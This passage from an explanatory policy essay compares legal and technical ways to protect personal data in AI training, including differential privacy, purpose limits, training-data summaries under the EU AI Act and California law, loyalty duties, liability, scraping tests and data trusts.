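| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team compares its model with ordinary ones from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design may explain part of the gap between it and VaultGemma. The drop is steepest on general knowledge, probably because the training procedure cannot easily distinguish a rare fact from a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats this as a general tension between privacy and factual reliability.

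VaultGemma's guarantee also covers less than it may seem to, because it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. The carers' post would fit in one sequence, but if another site had copied it, the two copies would count separately and the limit would rise from 7.4 to e⁴, or about 55. Google sampled some documents up to seven times. For a passage in seven sequences, the limit is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost no protection. These are worst cases, and the memorisation test showed no sign of them, but they are why developers also need to remove duplicates.

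Differential privacy suits fine-tuning better in one respect. A chatbot company knows which conversations belong to which account, so it could protect everything a user wrote as a single item. But differential privacy also reduces quality in fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% with ε = 8, a much weaker guarantee than VaultGemma's. Tightening ε to 3 lowered the score by only another two points, so most of the loss came from using the method at all.

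A law that required ε = 2 for every foundation model would therefore set model quality back by years. A narrower law could cover only particular data, such as conversations about health, or require developers to show through tests that a model does not repeat private details. Neither would stop an insurer from using a model to guess that the brother is ill, because differential privacy is designed to let a model learn how people with multiple sclerosis tend to write.

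### Purpose limits on trained models

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes extending purpose limitation from personal data to models. In its example, a university hospital trains a model to recognise depression from voice recordings that patients volunteered to improve treatment. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline. If neither the training data nor the model identifies anyone, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The insurer would need a lawful basis to assess callers, but it could ask for their consent and might deny insurance to applicants who refused.

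One proposed rule would let companies train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. A second would require anyone who trains a model to prove the dataset's original purpose and keep to it, even if the data is anonymous. Developers whose models could have high-risk secondary uses would register with a supervisory authority.

This is the only duty in the group that directly addresses inferences about other people. It would protect the hotline callers no matter whose recordings were used to train the model to recognise depression, and it would apply to the insurer that reads the brother's emails.

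No legislature has adopted the proposal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act focuses on particular uses of AI and largely ignores how models move from one use to another. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a further criticism by the law professor Douwe Korff, that the exceptions to purpose limitation in Article 10 of the act weaken the principle where people need it most.

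Critics have long objected that purpose limits obstruct open-ended research, which often finds uses that nobody planned. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that a safeguard against abuse of the results makes such research easier to support. That answer works for a hospital with one dataset but not for a developer with billions of web pages. The carers wrote to advise each other. A chatbot that advises carers arguably serves the same purpose, but the same model also writes advertisements. A strict reading of the second rule would end general-purpose models trained on the web. Lawmakers could keep much of the benefit by forbidding only certain reuses, such as health predictions for insurance or hiring.

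### Public summaries of training data

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data in public. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and a breach can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, and three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

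The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades developers' summaries of their training data. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Some of the best grades went to small or publicly funded projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss Apertus team. For usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both got a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C.

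AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Many developers named Common Crawl as a source without saying which dated snapshots they had used, so nobody could check which pages were in the data. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domains. Several summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

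Even a perfect summary might not mention the carers' forum. Under the template, large developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, and a small forum would fall below that cutoff.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released since 2022. It requires developers to disclose information on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether the datasets contain personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

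The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both published disclosures that cover the 12 topics but identify no specific datasets. The statute allows estimates and general descriptions, which in PYMNTS's view encourages companies to disclose as little as possible.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other AI disclosure rules.

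Disclosure does not keep anyone's data out of a model. Its value depends on who reads it, and few readers will be people whose data was used for training. A regulator could use a full list of domains to choose whom to investigate, and a patients' association could use one to find out which developers had copied its members' forum. The summaries published so far are too vague for either purpose.

### Duties of loyalty

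Richards and Hartzog want the law to require companies to act loyally towards people who trust them with information. Doctors and lawyers already have such duties. Under the proposed duty, a company could not use a person's data against that person's interests, even if the person had clicked "accept".

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, included a limited duty of loyalty that would have restricted companies to necessary uses of data. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

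A duty of loyalty is appealing for chatbots because people confide in them. A loyal provider could hardly treat a thumbs-down as permission to train on a conversation about someone's illness. If a user confides something about her brother, he might benefit too, since the provider would have to keep it confidential.

Solove and Hartzog accept in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that loyalty duties would apply only within relationships, and a scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it takes. Even within a relationship, the content of the duty is open to argument. A developer could maintain that training on conversations serves users by giving them a better chatbot. Critics also point out that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the uses that loyalty would forbid.

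### Liability for harmful outputs

A law could instead leave training unregulated and make developers pay when a model harms someone. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to filter its data and test for memorisation, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so.

Existing law offers little help to a person in the brother's position. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, but a privacy violation alone is not grounds for a claim under it. The GDPR allows claims for distress without a minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant has to prove the damage. American law lets people sue over the disclosure of private facts, but usually only if the disclosure reached the public at large. A chatbot's disclosure of a man's diagnosis to one employer may not meet that condition.

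The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could not show harm. Someone harmed when a chatbot reveals a true and damaging fact about them would have a different case, but would first have to discover what it had told someone else. Few people will, so developers can expect to pay damages for only a small share of the harm they cause.

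### A public-interest test for scraping

In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog would treat the mass scraping of personal data as a privilege that a company has to justify by showing that the scraping serves the public. They reject unrestricted scraping and a total ban. They also reject a system in which websites collect their users' consent and then sell the data, because companies would make the important decisions in deals with each other.

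They propose four principles for scraping. It should not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society. Its benefits to the public should outweigh the risks and at least match what the scraper gains. The process for deciding which uses are acceptable should be open and representative. Scraped data should keep the protection that other personal data has, unless this would be unworkable. A company could still make a profit, but a convenience such as more efficient office work would not be enough to justify scraping.

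The test would apply before collection and would not depend on anyone's consent or knowledge. It would cover effects on society, which play only a minor part in the GDPR's balancing test. General-purpose models would again be hard to assess. Companies buy chatbots largely to make office work more efficient, which fails the test, while patients use the same chatbots to understand their treatment, which might pass. Solove and Hartzog admit that the framework would be hard to create and would involve contested issues. Whoever applied it would have enormous discretion over which companies could build foundation models.

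Fixed rules leave less room for argument, and Solove and Hartzog suggest banning scraping for biometric purposes. The EU has a narrower ban. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web, with no exception for consent. This rule is much simpler for regulators to apply than the balancing test, though Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that even a simple rule is hard to enforce against a company outside their reach.

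### Representative actions and mass objections

People who cannot defend their data alone may be able to do so through an organisation. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and allows member states to let such bodies act without being asked. The consumer centre that took Meta to court in Cologne did not need instructions from each user. This helps people like the brother, because an organisation can challenge a whole practice without knowing who is in the data.

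Results so far are mixed. Complaints by noyb helped delay Meta's training, but German courts then refused to stop it. Claims for money are harder to combine. In 2014 Max Schrems collected claims from about 25,000 Facebook users for one lawsuit in Vienna, but in 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that he could bring only his own claim there. A 2020 EU directive made it easier for approved bodies to sue on behalf of consumers, but litigation is still slow, and the developer has usually finished the model by the time a court decides.

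An organisation could also collect objections from thousands of people before training starts, so that a developer could deal with them in one file. But the file itself could expose sensitive data. A multiple sclerosis society that sent a developer its members' names, for example, would reveal the diagnosis of everyone on the list. It would do better to ask the developer to leave out certain forums, which would protect both members and non-members.

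### Data trusts and cooperatives

In a data trust, trustees manage data or data rights for a group and have a legal duty to act in its interest. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its decisions. Either could negotiate with developers on behalf of many people and refuse uses that its members dislike.

UK Biobank shows that this kind of stewardship can work at scale, although it is a charity and not formally a trust. About 500,000 volunteers gave it samples and health information for research, and it decides which researchers may use them. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that it shared anonymised data with insurance companies, which many volunteers may not have expected. The volunteers do not elect its board.

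In a smaller case that is closer to AI training, the New Zealand Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked speakers to record phrases in the Māori language. Roughly 2,500 people contributed about 300 hours of speech within ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train speech recognition software and kept control of the data, which it manages for the community. Contributors knew who was asking, shared the aim and could see the benefit. Even sceptics of consent accept it under these conditions.

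Neither organisation can control data that others scrape. A developer that wants recordings of Māori speech can collect them from public videos without asking Te Hiku. Trusts and cooperatives also cover only people who join, and the brother has no reason to join one.

### Democratic control and payment

Viljoen would leave decisions about data to democratic institutions. A legislature could forbid insurers from making inferences about people's health, or allow public hospitals to train on patient records, without asking each person for consent. Either rule would cover the brother whether or not he took part.

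Voters sometimes decide data protection rules directly. In 2020, about 56% of Californian voters approved a measure that strengthened the state's privacy law but kept its exclusion of public information, so the measure did not protect people whose information was scraped from public web pages. Majorities may care little about a harm that falls on a few, and Solove and Hartzog quote the scholar Ngozi Okedigbe's warning that attempts to "democratize" rules on information often deepen existing inequalities. For example, a citizens' panel on training data might consist mainly of people with the time to attend.

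Others propose paying people for their data. Websites already sell access to their users' posts. Reddit began charging for its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay it about 60 million dollars a year. Reddit had around 70 million daily users at the time, so if it had passed on all the money, each would have received less than a dollar a year. A payment that small would not compensate someone whose illness had been disclosed, or change what a developer collects.

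Copyright offers a working model for larger groups. GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI over song lyrics, represents about 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. It can divide licence fees among them because they register their works. Many European countries also charge a levy on copying devices to compensate authors, since nobody could license each private copy. A similar levy on AI developers would have to go into a common fund, because no register could list every sentence that mentions a person. The fund could perhaps pay for audits and help people harmed by models. That could be useful, but a developer that had paid the levy might feel entitled to the data.

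### How the mechanisms compare

The table applies the four tests. In the last column, "if it sells there" means a state could enforce the rule against a foreign developer by fining it or shutting it out of the market, but would have little power over one with no sales or assets in the country.

| Mechanism | Works without contacting the person? | Protects people who never had a choice? | Acts before training? | Binds a developer abroad? |
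|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded sources, filters, removal of duplicates | Yes | Yes, except for data the filters miss | Yes | If it sells there |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes, for details that appear once or twice | During training | If it sells there |
| Purpose limits on models | Yes | Yes, including against inferences | Yes, and afterwards | If it sells there |
| Public summaries | Yes | Only if others act on them | No | If it sells there |
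| Duty of loyalty | Yes | Only people whom users mention | Yes | If it sells there |
| Liability for outputs | No, the person has to sue | If they find out | Only as a deterrent | If it has assets within reach |
| Public-interest test | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it sells there |
| Representative actions | Yes, where the body can sue unasked | Yes | Rarely | If it has assets within reach |
| Mass objections | No | No | If people object in time | If it sells there |
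| Trusts and cooperatives | No | No | Yes | Only by contract |
| Democratic control of uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it sells there |
| Levy or payment | A levy does | No | No | If it sells there |

Foreign developers are a problem for every mechanism, but some duties are easier to enforce abroad than others. A regulator cannot inspect a training set on another continent, but it can test a finished model for memorised personal data and block it if it fails. Rules tied to a product's release also have some influence on foreign developers. In August 2026, AIAL found only one Chinese company, MiniMax, that had published an EU summary. By December, its list also included ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's summary received one of the lowest grades.

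### Would strict limits favour companies that already have data?

Solove and Hartzog argue that a total ban on scraping would strengthen the biggest platforms, which already have their users' posts and conversations, and shut out smaller rivals that can only scrape. Amazon and X have announced that they would train on data they already hold, and Zoom changed its terms in 2023 to allow this but retreated after public criticism. A ban in one region could also distort models. If developers could scrape American pages but not European ones, their models would contain less information about Europe.

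Rules can favour large companies even without a ban. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, finds that most of the cost of complying with the GDPR is fixed, so it burdens small firms and independent developers most. The report warns that parts of the Digital Omnibus could entrench incumbents despite the aim of helping small businesses. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the members that supported or advised the project. They would benefit from lighter rules, but the warning about incumbents does not favour the largest of them.

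The argument is strong against a rule that requires consent only for scraping, because Meta can ask every Facebook user for consent, while a start-up cannot find the people on the pages it copies. It is weaker against the duties in the table. Small developers earned some of the best grades for their summaries, so publishing a good one cannot be very expensive. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, respecting websites' refusals barely reduced general performance. Differential privacy would be the exception, since it needs huge batches and many chips. Google used 2,048 chips for a model far smaller than its flagship products.

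Lawmakers could also apply the same duties to scraped data and to data that a company already holds. A ban on training with health details would then prevent Meta from using its users' posts about their illnesses, just as it would prevent a start-up from using posts on the carers' forum. The Irish commission's agreements on private messages already restrict the companies with the most data, because only companies with access to people's messages could train on them.
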